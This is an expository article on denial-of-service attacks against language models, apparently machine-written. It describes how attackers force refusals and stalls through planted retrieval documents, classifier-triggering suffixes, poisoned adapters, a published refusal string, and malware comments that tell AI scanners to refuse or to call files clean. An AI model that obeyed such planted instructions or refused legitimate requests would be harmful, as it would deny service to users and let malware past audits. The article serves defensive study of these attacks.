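# Denial-of-service attacks that force refusals or stalls in language models

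## Refusals, running costs and availability: the background

A denial-of-service attack on a language model deliberately deprives legitimate users of the model's service, or delays the service until it is of little use. Attackers have two main ways to do this. They can cause a forced refusal, in which the model or a filter around it declines a request it should answer. They can also make the model work far longer than the task needs, so that the answer comes late or never, other people wait, and somebody pays for the extra computation. A jailbreak, the better-known attack on these systems, has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to get a model to produce content that its developer has restricted.

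Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that looks up product reviews to answer shoppers' questions. Over several messages, one shopper gets it to write instructions for something its developer has prohibited. Another person never talks to the assistant, but posts a review with a few extra lines of text that make the assistant reply that it cannot help whenever a shopper's question brings up that review. The first attacker gets more out of the assistant than the rules allow, while the second denies its help to other shoppers. Both attacks use only text, and both work because a model's behaviour depends on whatever text it reads. Does that make them the same kind of attack, or do their different aims and victims put them in separate categories?

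### Availability and denial of service

Computer security traditionally sorts harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can get it. Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys information without authority and, by extension, that a system does what its owner meant it to do. Availability means that a system gives its legitimate users timely and reliable service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2017) follows federal law in defining availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information", and grades a loss of it by how badly the disruption would hurt an organisation or individuals.

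Denial of service is an attack on availability, and it includes delay. NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* covers both preventing authorised access and "the delaying of time-critical operations", and adds that time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. A server that answers every request can therefore still be effectively unavailable to its users if the answers come too late.

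A forced refusal fits this scheme less neatly than a stall (a response that never finishes, or finishes too late to be useful), because the refusal arrives promptly and the server is healthy. It could be called a breach of integrity, since the system doesn't perform as intended and its output is exactly what the attacker wanted. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, nonetheless puts such cases under availability. Its definition depends on whether other people can get "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functionality, and it counts a failure to generate helpful outputs as a loss of availability. That seems the better reading for the retailer's assistant, because a prompt refusal doesn't help shoppers.

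The familiar way to deny service is to flood a server. The attacker, often with many hijacked machines, sends more traffic than the server can handle, and legitimate requests get lost in the crowd. An algorithmic-complexity attack needs much less traffic, because it consists of inputs chosen to trigger the most work that the program handling them can ever do. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, worked the idea out for hash tables, a structure that programs use for quick look-ups. A hash table computes a number from each item and uses that number to assign the item to one of many buckets. With ordinary data the items spread out, and storing *n* of them takes time roughly proportional to *n*. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to compare each newcomer with all the items already there, which makes

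0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

comparisons, so the time grows with the square of *n*. By chance this practically never happens (with *b* buckets the probability is (1/*b*)^(*n*−1)). An attacker who knows the hash function, and who controls what goes into it, can make it happen at will.

Crosby and Wallach used 30 minutes of processor time to search for short strings that all hash to zero in one version of the programming language Perl. They found 46 and joined them in threes to make 46³, or about 97,000, colliding strings of 24 characters each. That version of Perl took almost two hours to store them, compared with about two seconds for similar strings built to collide in a different version. They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions, by sending it chosen packets at less than the speed of a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping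 as much as 71% of its traffic. A similar attack had a smaller effect on Squid, which stores copies of web pages, adding only about 1.7 milliseconds to each request.

Two more points from that work apply to language models. First, limiting the size of the input can defeat the attack. The Apache web server by default accepts at most 100 header fields in a request, and even a quadratic algorithm does little work on an input that small. Second, Crosby and Wallach distinguish operations that are slow only because somebody chose a poor algorithm from those that inherently need a lot of computation, such as certain cryptographic steps. A better hash function fixes the hash table, but generating a long text is in the second group, since long answers are often what a user wants and there is no faulty algorithm to replace.

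### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In NIST's taxonomy, a jailbreak is an attack in which a user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output through the ordinary input box. Methods range from asking the model to play a character without scruples to running an automated search for strings that make it begin its answer with agreement. NIST puts this aim in a fourth category, misuse enablement, alongside availability, integrity and privacy (its term for confidentiality). The separate category makes sense because a successful jailbreak doesn't have to leak data or interrupt service.

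Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads and that the model treats as an instruction. It works because applications send the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any retrieved documents to the model as one run of text, with no separate channels for commands and data. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. It calls prompt injection direct when users type the overriding instructions themselves, and indirect when a third party plants them in a web page, an email or a review. NIST observes that in many indirect cases the person harmed is the primary user.

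Early demonstrations collected by NIST show how indirect prompt injection can reduce availability without involving forbidden content. In one, the planted text said that the model was not permitted to use its search tool. In another, it instructed the model to complete a time-consuming task before answering. In a third, it instructed the model to begin its sentences with the end-of-response marker, so the user received an empty reply.

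The two terms are often confused because "jailbreak" refers to a result and "prompt injection" to a route. A planted document can contain a jailbreak, so NIST lists the same techniques under several headings. "Forced refusal" also refers to a result, which an attacker can reach by more than one route. The planted text may instruct the model to decline. It may also contain no instruction and merely look dangerous enough to trigger a filter, in which case it no longer fits the definition of prompt injection.

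### Where a refusal comes from

A shopper who reads "I can't help with that" usually has no means of knowing what produced the sentence. There are three possible sources.

The oldest source of refusals is the model's own training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, partly to curb harmful output. The model generates this kind of refusal word by word, like any other text, and everything in the input influences it. A sentence planted in the input can therefore make a refusal more or less likely.

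A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or responses and blocks those it judges unsafe. If it blocks a request, the main model may never run. If it screens the output, it can cut off an answer halfway. NIST warns that classifiers can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. This warning concerns jailbreaks, where the classifier lets unsafe content through, but a classifier can also block safe content by mistake.

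The remaining source is the provider's programming interface, through which other companies' software calls the model. It commonly returns a short code with the text, indicating whether generation stopped because the answer was complete, it reached a length limit, or the provider halted it on safety grounds. The safety code often just passes on a classifier's verdict, but it deserves separate treatment because its effect depends on how the deployer's software handles it. If the software shows a message or tries another model, the deployer may lose only a single reply. If it checks only the text, it can treat an empty or incomplete reply as a finished job and carry on, which can spoil a whole batch of work.

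All of these mechanisms can go wrong without an attacker. Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests with no attacker involved, is an ordinary defect of safety training and classifiers. An attacker who forces a refusal exploits the same tendency.

### From request to bill

Stalls and inflated bills arise from how a server handles a request. The server splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes them together in one pass or a few. Output is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot produce a whole answer at once. Xu and Parhi (2025) describe the process in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*. Given the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the model predicts *x*ₙ₊₁, appends it to the sequence, and uses the longer sequence to predict *x*ₙ₊₂.

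The model generates tokens until it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the answer as complete, or reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens the server allows for one request. Deployers can usually set a lower cap. Nobody knows in advance when the end-of-sequence token will come, because a one-line question may call for one word or fifty pages. An attacker who can keep that token from appearing can make the model continue until it reaches the cap.

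While the loop runs, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them at each step. These results take up a lot of memory. For example, a fairly small model with 32 layers might store 8 "keys" and 8 "values" per token in each layer. If each key or value contains 128 numbers at two bytes per number, this takes 32 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens then uses about 0.16 gigabytes by the time it ends. With 20,000 output tokens, it uses about 2.75 gigabytes.

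The processor works on many requests together, typically advancing each by one token per step, so one person's long answer can delay other people's. With 40 gigabytes free for intermediate results, the server in this example has room for about 254 of the short requests at their full length, but only 14 of the long ones. Further requests have to queue, or the server pauses running ones and resumes them later. A long answer also occupies memory for many more steps, which slows the queue further.

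Many current models generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. In this text, the model works towards its answer by trying out steps and checking them. Users often see only a summary of it or nothing at all. The server generates reasoning tokens in the same loop as other output and holds them in the same memory, and providers usually bill them as output. A model can generate thousands of tokens to produce a one-sentence reply.

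Time and price then follow from two simple sums. Let *n* be the number of input tokens and *m* the number of output tokens, with reasoning tokens included in *m*:

time ≈ (time to read the input) + *m* × (time per step)

price = *n* × (price per input token) + *m* × (price per output token)

Providers generally charge several times more for an output token than for an input token. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and generates 50 output tokens a second. The short request above would cost $0.004, and its output would take 4 seconds to generate. The long one, with the same input, would cost $0.202 and take 400 seconds. The price is about 50 times higher and the generation time 100 times longer, so a reported amplification factor (the ratio of use under attack to use without it) depends on what the researchers counted.

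### Who bears the harm, and what the attacker can see

The provider is the company that runs the model, the deployer is the company that builds a product on it, and the end user is the person asking a question. An attack uses up the provider's capacity, so its other customers may have to wait even though they have no connection to the target. A deployer who pays by the token receives the bill, and may lose business when the product refuses or hangs. An attack meant only to run up the bill is usually called denial of wallet. The end user loses time or goes without an answer. One organization can be both provider and deployer. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines, for example, gets no bill per token, but its hardware is finite and its staff will have to wait. Under a flat subscription, the provider absorbs the cost of a long answer that a pay-per-token deployer would have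 paid for.

How practical an attack is depends a good deal on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each change to an input shifts the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. White-box methods can still be useful against closed commercial systems, because some inputs transfer between models. An attacker can compute an input on a model whose parameters anyone may download, then try it on a closed system. NIST reports such transfer for jailbreaks. Transfer of forced refusals and runaway outputs needs separate evidence, since an input that makes one model fail to stop may have no effect on another that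 produces its end-of-sequence token under different conditions or has a lower cap on output length.

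## How attackers make a model refuse legitimate requests

A refusal is forced if an attacker adds something to the material a model reads or learns from, and this causes the model, or a filter around it, to refuse a legitimate request that the model would otherwise have answered. The definition excludes refusals by a model that is simply overcautious.

Write *q* for the request, *c* for everything else the model reads with it, and *a* for the attacker's addition. Let *R* equal 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. A forced refusal then means

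*R*(*q*, *c*) = 0 and *R*(*q*, *c* + *a*) = 1

If the attacker tampers with the model instead of its input, the input stays the same and *R* itself changes.

Without the requirement that *R*(*q*, *c*) = 0, an attacker would get credit for refusals that would have happened anyway. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) asked a question-answering system 7,405 questions from a standard test set before attacking it. They discarded the 3,173 questions it failed to answer, because an attack that did nothing would have scored 43% on the full set.

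Refusing a legitimate request is the result of an attack, rather than a defect, when an attacker controls the added text that causes it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused, without any tampering, to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question set off a filter for sexual content.

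Researchers also need to check that the attack caused the refusal, because a model may answer a question once and decline it the next time for trivial reasons. When Shafran and colleagues reworded questions without an attack, between 5% and 14% of them, depending on the model, went from answered to unanswered. A 10% success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack works unless the researchers have ruled out this kind of variation.

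### Text that trips a safeguard classifier

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked the classifiers that screen requests before a model sees them. In their main scenario, a user's software wraps each prompt in a template and sends the result to a server that the attacker cannot tamper with. The attacker alters the template, either by exploiting a software flaw that allows changes to files or by tricking the user into using an altered version. Every later request then carries a short added text that makes the classifier block safe requests.

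Someone who can change files on a victim's machine could do cruder damage, such as shutting the program down. The advantage of a doctored template is that it's harder to notice, since the user sees only a service that keeps refusing. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues wanted the added text to be short and not obviously dangerous. Their search minimises

loss = (average penalty when the classifier does not output "unsafe") + 0.0001 × (length in characters)² + 0.1 × (similarity to the starting text)

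The starting text is an openly harmful request, which the classifier would block on its own. Each round of the search tries replacing or deleting small pieces of it, discards versions that block too few safe prompts, and keeps the remaining version with the lowest loss. Over about 50 rounds, the request shrinks to a fragment that means little to a human reader but still triggers the classifier. Much of this shortening comes from the squared length term, which adds about 3.2 to the loss for a text of 179 characters, the average that an existing jailbreak search method produced on this task, but only 0.16 for one of 40 characters.

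The method for choosing replacements comes from jailbreak research and needs white-box access. This is realistic for Llama Guard, a family of classifiers whose parameters Meta publishes. With the text at the end of the prompt, the attack blocked 96.3% of safe requests on the first Llama Guard, 97.2% on the second version and 98.8% on the third. The requests included general questions, programming, mathematics and reading comprehension, so one text could block many kinds of task. Placing the text at a random position lowered the rates to 53.5%, 79.6% and 83.5%, but a template normally puts its text in a fixed place. The attack was less effective on long user prompts.

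Attackers who could only query Llama Guard 3 still blocked about 85% of requests by adding text to the end. The same approach was much less effective against general-purpose models whose refusals come from their own training, blocking 52.7% of requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. Text computed on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, a close relative, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning protects GPT-4o, but they didn't test that explanation, and GPT-4o does not generate reasoning tokens before it answers.

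Zhang and colleagues tested two defences from jailbreak research on the white-box attack. One makes random changes to the input to try to disrupt the attacker's text, and the other adds a counter-text optimised to restore the right verdict. At best, these reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. They also made the classifier much less accurate, so that it caught fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and blocked more than 10% of safe ones with no attack present. Inspecting the template is a better remedy. The added text has to sit in a file on the user's side, so comparing that file with a clean copy would expose it. The researchers also advise users who see many failed requests to check the request's whole path by hand.

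*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to classifiers that screen images together with text. The attacker alters harmless photographs of pets or landscapes, posts them online, and waits for people to use them in requests to an image-editing or question-answering service. This doesn't require access to anyone's computer. A fixed limit on how much each pixel value can change keeps the alterations too small to see.

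The attacker can't know what a user will type alongside the picture. Tuning the image against a sample of likely prompts covers only part of what people ask, and matching it to one unsafe image tends to copy that image's peculiarities. Shi and colleagues instead collected many unsafe images and adjusted the harmless one until the classifier's internal representation of it resembled those of the group as a whole. In tests on four image-and-text classifiers, where simulated users wrote prompts the attacker had not seen, the altered images got 78% to 84% of requests blocked. An attacker can also influence the stated reason for the block, such as violence, by choosing which unsafe images to imitate. This could hurt the user further if the service penalises repeat offenders.

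The most recent extension of the classifier attack also assumes white-box access. It shows that the weakness extends beyond text classifiers, but not that an outsider could exploit it in a closed commercial filter.

### Documents planted for retrieval

Many products give a model access to a collection of documents, such as customer reviews or company records, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and passes them to the model with the question. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore get text into the model's input.

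Shafran and colleagues built a "blocker document" aimed at one particular question. It has two parts joined end to end. The first is the question itself, which gets the document retrieved because nothing resembles a question more closely than its own wording. The system retrieved the blocker more than 97% of the time, and never retrieved one written for a different question in the test set. The second part suppresses the answer. It has to overcome the other retrieved documents, because the system normally retrieved five and the attacker had written only one.

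They compared several ways of writing the second part. The simplest is an instruction to ignore the other documents and decline, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. Their own method starts with 50 meaningless tokens and uses no instruction. In each round, it tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the target question after each, and keeps the replacement that brings the reply closest to a chosen refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model or embedding the system uses, but does need to edit the document and query the system many times. The search took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 queries for each blocked question.

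The chosen refusal could cite a lack of information, a risk of harm or a risk of misleading the user. The table gives the range of results for the optimised documents across these three refusals, two document collections and two embedding models. A question counts as jammed if the system answered it before the blocker document was added but not afterwards. A response of "I don't know" counts as not answering.

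| Model | Share of questions jammed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51–60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28–45% |

Shafran and colleagues attribute the jamming to the content of the planted document. That document also pushes a genuine one out of the five, so they checked whether the loss explained some of the failures.

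The plain instruction often did better than the optimised text, with a 90% success rate on Llama-2-7B in one setting, but it works only if the model obeys instructions in retrieved documents. StruQ, a defence that trains models to keep instructions and data apart, made plain instructions less successful on two of the three models tested, but optimised blockers mostly became more effective. SecAlign, another defence, also trains models to avoid undesired replies. It reduced the success rate of optimised blockers to 5–20% and that of plain instructions to 10% or less. The test covered only 20 questions, and a model trained this way may also ignore some instructions it should follow.

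Blocker documents built for small models rarely worked on larger commercial ones. They jammed at most 13% of questions, and usually far fewer, on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 and the biggest Llama 3.1 models. Rewording alone can produce rates in this range. When the researchers optimised directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each, they jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. These results show that the attack is possible, but the sample is too small to give much indication of how often it would succeed.

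Suo and colleagues avoided the thousands of queries with an attack called MutedRAG. The attacker writes a document that contains text to get it retrieved and an openly dangerous request, surrounded by wording that makes the model respond to that request instead of the user's. The model then refuses because of its safety training. An attacker who knows which embedding model the system uses can also group similar questions and write one document for each group.

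When GPT-4 wrote the answers, MutedRAG blocked 79% of the questions in one collection and about 25% in two others, using one planted document per question and no knowledge of the embedding. Without an attack, the system had failed on 43% of questions in the first collection, compared with 13% in the others. The genuine documents in the first collection may often have given the model too little information to answer, which would have made it easier for the planted document to cause a refusal. Because the results varied so much between collections, a single success rate should not be treated as a property of a model.

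Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so models from 2025 and 2026 may respond differently. The optimised blockers look like gibberish, which is a weakness regardless of the model they target. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, averaged about 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents, and a filter on that score separated the two well. The filter would miss a plain instruction in good English, and an attacker could also make the search favour natural wording.

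Rewording the user's question before retrieval cut jamming to 16% or less, though it takes extra time and sometimes stops the system from answering a question it would otherwise have answered. Retrieving ten documents instead of five helped less, reducing jamming from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

### Refusals taught through training data

An attacker can also train the model itself to refuse, without changing the user's prompt or documents. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, did this with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train to customise a large model with little computation. The attacker trains an adapter that is useful for ordinary tasks but refuses questions about a chosen topic or group, uploads it to a public platform such as Hugging Face, and waits for somebody to build a product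 on it.

The main experiment used 10,000 training examples: 8,500 taught the model to follow instructions, 300 taught ordinary safety refusals and 1,200 were poisoned. Al Mamun and colleagues paired requests about a target, such as men or the US Democratic Party, with polite refusals. They also included the same requests with a different group substituted, and gave those helpful answers. The contrast teaches the model to refuse because of the group rather than the subject of the question.

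At that 12% poisoning rate, four models refused between 88% and 91% of requests on the targeted topics and about 2% on others. When 2% of the data was poisoned, Llama-2-7B still refused 68% of targeted requests. The attack needed much less poisoned data when the researchers chose a narrower target, the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. Poisoning 0.2% of the data, or 20 examples in 10,000, produced refusal rates of 73% on Llama-2-7B and 76% on Llama-3.1-8B. General helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of clean models, so a standard evaluation would not have detected the attack.

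The researchers added a poisoned adapter to ChatDoctor, an open medical chatbot, and then trained the system on genuine medical conversations. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it refused 23% of medical questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but few of the same questions from other patients. In a second application, a model summarised CVs and then judged the candidates. At the same poisoning rate, it rejected 27% of suitable CVs from Stanford graduates, compared with 2% when the same CVs named a different university.

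Existing detectors did badly. One that inspects an adapter's parameters classified all ten poisoned adapters as clean. Detectors that look for unusual internal activity were 5% to 13% accurate on the poisoned models, compared with 98% or more on conventional attacks that use a hidden trigger word. Discarding the half of the training data that was hardest for the model to learn removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would.

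Al Mamun and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse. Suppose that it refuses a certain kind of request with probability *p*, and the attacker wants to raise this to *α*. The smallest possible change to the model's distribution of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another), is

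*D*(*α*‖*p*) = *α* ln(*α*/*p*) + (1 − *α*) ln((1 − *α*)/(1 − *p*))

For example, raising the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.9 changes the model's output distribution by about 3.8 nats, measured as KL divergence from the original. Raising the probability of some new behaviour from 0.0001 to 0.9 changes it by about 8.0 nats, plus a further amount if the attacker also wants to change the wording within that behaviour. A smaller change leaves less for a detector to find. Refusal takes the smaller change when the model was originally at least as likely to refuse as to show the new behaviour. Al Mamun and colleagues also claim this whenever the new behaviour needs rewording, however likely it was to begin with, but that does not follow.

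Zhang and colleagues tried a less targeted attack, teaching models to refuse everything. Ten poisoned examples, submitted through OpenAI's customisation service, made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of safe requests. With twenty examples that tied refusal to a harmless-looking sentence, it refused 78% when that sentence was present. GPT-4o refused only 2% under the first attack and 12.5% under the second. These results, like those for adapters, concern models released before 2025.

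To poison a model into refusing requests, an attacker must control some of its training data or persuade a developer to adopt a poisoned adapter. Retraining on clean data only partly removes the refusals. After long training on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, a poisoned Llama-2-7B still refused 19% to 27% of requests on its targeted topics. Prevention looks more promising, because safety training needs only a few hundred refusal examples, few enough for people to read. A deployer can test a stranger's adapter by asking the model the same questions about many different groups and comparing the refusal rates. However, the deployer has to guess what to test, and may miss a target as narrow as one party's healthcare policy.

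### The test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally created a much simpler way to force refusals. Since the Claude 4 models of 2025, when a classifier cuts off an answer partway through, the user's software receives the partial text and a refusal code, but no explanation. Developers needed to test that their products could handle this, preferably without writing anything prohibited. An early version of Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore included a fixed string of characters that would trigger the refusal.

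The security researcher Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explained that the string worked wherever it appeared in Claude's input. An attacker could put it in a form field, a support ticket, a program's error log or a group chat, then wait for an application to include that text in a prompt. The attacker needed neither technical skill nor access to the model. Frichette regards this as a risk in how applications handle untrusted text, not as a flaw in Claude. But the provider had published a string that could stop Claude in any application, and the deployers who had to guard against it might never have read the page where it appeared.

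The string could keep causing refusals after the message that contained it. A language model doesn't retain earlier calls, so a chat application stores the conversation and resends it with every new message. Once the string was in the stored history, Claude refused all later messages, even harmless ones. Anthropic warned in its documentation that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the offending turn. In a shared conversation, one participant could block everyone until an operator stepped in.

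The string could also defeat an automated audit. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a system that asks Claude to read a document or source code and decide which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before any check starts. If the software treats this as a normal completion, the document escapes the audit.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. A version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation from that month no longer contains the string. This is consistent with Frichette's report but doesn't prove the patch, since deleting a string from a web page doesn't change how a server handles it. Before the patch, attackers could use the string to reliably force refusals from commercial models of 2025, without the optimisation or training that the other methods require.

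### Filters, resets and fallbacks

While the string still worked, a deployer could block it with a text filter. Frichette and Olejnik both recommend removing such reserved strings from user input, retrieved documents and the output of other programs before they reach the model. When the string is public and fixed, a filter can match it exactly with little compute. Filtering does little against Zhang and colleagues' classifier attack, because each run of the search can produce a different text, and it does nothing against a poisoned adapter, because the user's input contains nothing to remove.

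Resetting the context works if the harmful text entered once and stayed in the history. The deployer can delete only the turn that caused the problem, which preserves the user's earlier work, or clear the whole conversation if that turn can't be identified. A reset fails if the text comes back, either because a doctored template adds it to the next request or because a retrieval system, as may happen, fetches the same blocker document when the user repeats the question. Someone then has to repair the template or remove the document. Leaving out the retrieved documents one at a time and asking again would show which one was responsible.

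A fallback sends the refused request to another model. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends this, noting that the model that refused will usually refuse again. A fallback should work well against texts tuned to one model, because these transferred poorly to other models in the experiments. It should also work when a poisoned adapter causes the refusal, provided that the second model doesn't use the same adapter. It offers less protection against a plainly worded instruction, which the second model may also follow. For work such as compliance checks, Olejnik suggests marking the item "assessment incomplete" and examining it with a method that doesn't depend on a language model.

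None of this happens unless the software detects the refusal. According to Anthropic's current guidance, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Refused requests in a batch also appear among the successes. Anthropic advises deployers to count refusals separately, and Frichette suggests an alert when the number jumps. The response now also includes the policy category behind the refusal, which may help an operator notice, for example, that a gardening assistant has started refusing questions on cybersecurity grounds.

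### Borderline cases

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces ordinary over-refusal to harmless cues that a model comes to associate with refusal during safety training because they appeared alongside harmful requests. A refusal is a defect when the user happens to include such a cue, but it is forced when someone else discovers the cue and plants it in a review to stop a retailer's assistant from answering. The two replies may be identical, so evidence that a refusal was forced has to come from where the cue originated and whether the model answers once it is removed.

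The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, put Anthropic's test string on every page of his site to keep Claude away. When he asked Claude about a page, the chat paused and showed a notice from the safety filters of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method was unreliable because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, and because the string worked only in certain formatting. A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude from working with his code, and Aphyr thought it probably would.

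His case exactly fits the formula at the start of this section, since Claude would have answered, Aphyr added the string, and the string caused the refusal he wanted. It is unclear whether he was an attacker and whether a request to read his pages was legitimate. He was entitled to withhold his own writing, and refusing to serve a page to a machine does not wrong the person who sent the machine. But the string stopped the whole conversation, which might have included work that had nothing to do with Aphyr. It seems fairest to treat the block on his own pages as access control and the interruption of a stranger's other work as a forced refusal, though the same string caused both. Someone who put the string in a shared project, or in an email to another person's assistant, would not have the excuse of ownership.

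Al Mamun and colleagues' adapters deny service even though the model still answers nearly everybody, because the definition applies to each request separately. The service is unavailable to a patient whom the chatbot turns away because of her ethnicity. This forced refusal can also be called discrimination or censorship, which describe the harm better. An operator watching only the total refusal rate would hardly notice the attack. If 1% of requests concern the targeted topic, and the model refuses 90% of these and 2% of all others, its overall refusal rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.9%.

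The CV screener fits the definition least well, because the recruiter who makes the request still gets a verdict. The forced refusal happens one step earlier, when the model declines to summarise a Stanford graduate's CV. The next step treats the missing summary as a lack of qualifications, so the candidate, who never used the system, doesn't get the job.

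## Malware written to make AI analysis tools refuse

An attacker who plants a blocker document among a shop's reviews only wants the model to refuse. Some malware writers have started to use similar text to try to get their files past security checks. Security teams now ask language models to inspect suspicious files, and a model that refuses to inspect a file gives no warning about it, so the file may get through.

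### How a suspicious file reaches a model

A conventional scanner compares a file with known malware, or runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do little damage) and records what it does. Some tools now also extract readable text from the file, such as source code, comments and error messages, and ask a language model about it, for example whether the program is malicious or what one of its functions does. The answer helps the tool or a human analyst decide whether to block the file, release it or investigate further.

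Malware authors can write to the model in a program's comments. A computer skips comments when it runs the program, so they can contain anything without affecting how the malware works, but the scanner still sends them to the model. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) distinguishes such text from older ways of resisting analysis, such as encrypting the code or checking whether an analyst's tools are running. Those methods make the program itself harder to examine, while the new text targets the model that reads what has been extracted from the program. It exploits the same flaw as other indirect prompt injection.

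Scanners are built to read suspicious files, so malware authors don't have to get their text retrieved first, as Shafran and colleagues did with their blocker documents. But malware authors usually don't know which model a scanner uses and can't send it thousands of trial queries. That may be why the cases below rely on plain language or a published string instead of the optimised gibberish in the research papers.

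### Copied comments and malicious packages

Fetterman counts FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, as the first malware of this type. A two-line comment at the top, addressed to any language model, describes the script as harmless code that only generates prime numbers, but it contains no code for generating them. Google's threat researchers have reported FRUITSHELL in real attacks.

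In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four separate actors. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one evasion text to an instructor in red teaming, the practice of attacking an organisation with its consent to test its defences. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack. Such copying is weak evidence that the text works, because pasting a comment takes little effort and the person who pastes it rarely learns how a victim's scanner responded.

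FRUITSHELL's comment is meant to produce a false "harmless" verdict, while other malware is meant to prevent any verdict. The leaked code of Shai-Hulud, malware that steals credentials from software developers, contained the Claude test string described in the previous section. According to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), the string was meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from analysing the malware. If Anthropic has patched the string, as Frichette reports, this trick no longer works.

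In June 2026, related malware called Hades appeared in packages on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install code. The security company Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, many of which imitated or altered software for biologists. SC Media then reported another 23 package versions. The malware downloads a program that runs JavaScript and uses it to steal passwords, access keys and other credentials from developers' machines. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, one way the newer packages started the theft was through a .pth file, a type of configuration file that Python processes whenever it starts.

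ESET's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article by the Slovak security company, summarises what investigators found in front of the malicious JavaScript. Socket reported fake system instructions and content chosen to violate a model provider's usage policies. The policy-violating content could make a model refuse. StepSecurity, another company investigating the same campaign, found an instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, which could make a model give a wrong answer. A scanner's operator is more likely to notice a refusal, which leaves an obvious gap, than a false "clean", which looks like any other result.

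ESET also describes a JavaScript package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. Its author apparently wanted to fill the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. A five-token phrase repeated 40,000 times, for example, takes up 200,000 tokens. A tool that cuts off whatever doesn't fit would then send the model only the padding.

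### Thirty-eight false alarms

macOS.Gaslight is Mac malware that steals browser data and stored passwords and lets its operator type commands on the victim's machine. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and an Apple security update drew attention to it in early June. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. The attribution rests partly on the name of Apple's rule for detecting the malware, which places the rule in a family that SentinelLABS already associated with North Korean activity.

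The program contains 38 false system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes of text. They report expired access tokens, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security flaws that do not exist. The formatting imitates the markers an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining. A model that mistakes the messages for real tool output could conclude that its session has broken down.

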